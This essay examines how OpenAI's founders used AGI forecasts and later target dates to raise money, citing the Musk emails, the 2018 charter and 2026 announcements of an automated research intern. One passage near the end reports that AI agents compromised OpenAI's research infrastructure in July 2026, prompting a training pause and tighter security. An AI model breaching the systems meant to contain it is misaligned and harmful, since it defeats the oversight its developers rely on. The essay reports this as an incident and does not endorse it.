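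Most of the requests in this email would have made sense with a much later date, although the date looks like their cause because it comes first and the money follows from it. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics chips. A laboratory that wanted the best results each year would have needed thousands more chips whether it expected AGI in 2025 or 2045. The early date mattered mainly to the last item, because a commanding lead in hardware is worth much more if AGI is near.

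Sutskever's schedule was badly wrong. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would have proved a long-standing theorem. Robotics is still not solved, and AI proved such theorems years later than he expected. A tenfold improvement every year for four years is a factor of 10,000, which takes about twenty years at the usual pace of Moore's law. Yet the schedule supported a good decision, because he was right that more computing power would bring much better AI and that OpenAI would need far more money than it had.

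The founders did not always act as if they believed the forecast. In September 2017, two months after telling Musk that AGI might be six years away, Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with him over control of a planned company. They admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded. They compared themselves with AI experts who don't worry about safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

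Brockman came closest to stating that dates raise money. On 31 January 2018 he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. But he was reporting to a donor he wanted to keep, so he had reason to make fundraising sound easy. The people who agreed to see him may also have already been interested.

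Investors do have a good reason to ask when. The company that OpenAI set up in 2019 capped the return of its first investors at 100 times what they put in. Somebody who wants 20% a year needs to receive

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times

the original sum after ten years, and

1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 times

after thirty. If the company eventually pays either the full 100 times or nothing, a 6% chance of success is enough to justify the investment when AGI is ten years away. When it is thirty years away, even certainty is not enough, unless the investor can sell the stake to somebody else in the meantime. A founder who could only promise AGI some day would have had to rely on donors. Altman, however, told Musk that OpenAI had made clear to its first investors that they should never expect a profit, so some of them may not have done this calculation.

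Other explanations fit the correspondence at least as well. In March 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that four or five large corporations seemed willing to invest just to get access to its work. In December 2018, when Musk insisted that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", he was comparing it with Google and DeepMind. The draft announcement of the new company in March 2019 justified many billions of dollars by the exponential growth in the field's spending on computing, and gave no year for AGI.

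On this evidence, OpenAI needed money mainly because its rivals had more computers. Its founders used a date to convince possible backers that the money might pay off in time, and Brockman thought it worked. The emails do not show that anybody invested because of the date, or that OpenAI would have asked for less if it had expected AGI in 2040.

One of OpenAI's public commitments does depend on a forecast. In the charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". But OpenAI would make this forecast itself, and it would lose a great deal by agreeing that a rival had met the condition.

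### OpenAI's target dates

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI began to announce its own dates, as targets rather than forecasts. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reports that Altman promised on a livestream an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. An automated AI researcher is the closest thing today to the seed AI that the Singularity Institute hoped to build by around 2008.

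On the same day, OpenAI completed its change into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which made it easier to raise capital. An ambitious date would have appealed to new investors, but the timing is weak evidence of motive because a company is likely to announce its plans and its new structure together. Altman also said OpenAI was already tracking progress towards these dates internally, which suggests it had not invented them for the livestream.

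OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first target, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were contributing 3.1 working days of effort for every day the research staff worked. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to decide that it had succeeded. Yudkowsky's target dates set a stricter test, because anyone could see in 2010 that no Singularity had happened.

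OpenAI gives political reasons for publishing all this. It says it wants the public to understand where AI is heading so that people can have a say in it, and that the law should require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Even if these reasons are sincere, OpenAI could also benefit when investors read the announcement.

A target date can also make the people who set it hurry. OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 provides a partial test. On 20 July, with its first deadline less than two months away, it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it tightened security restrictions on its most capable model, Astra, and the computing power allotted to that class of models in this kind of training fell by a further 59% within a week. OpenAI evidently did not put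 the deadline above everything else. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, and OpenAI still announced success on time, so it did not have to choose between safety and the date.

OpenAI's next target will be a harder test, because the company has named a month, March 2028, and says it does not yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely. It has promised to slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. If it did, investors who put in money because of the 2028 date would have a reason to object.
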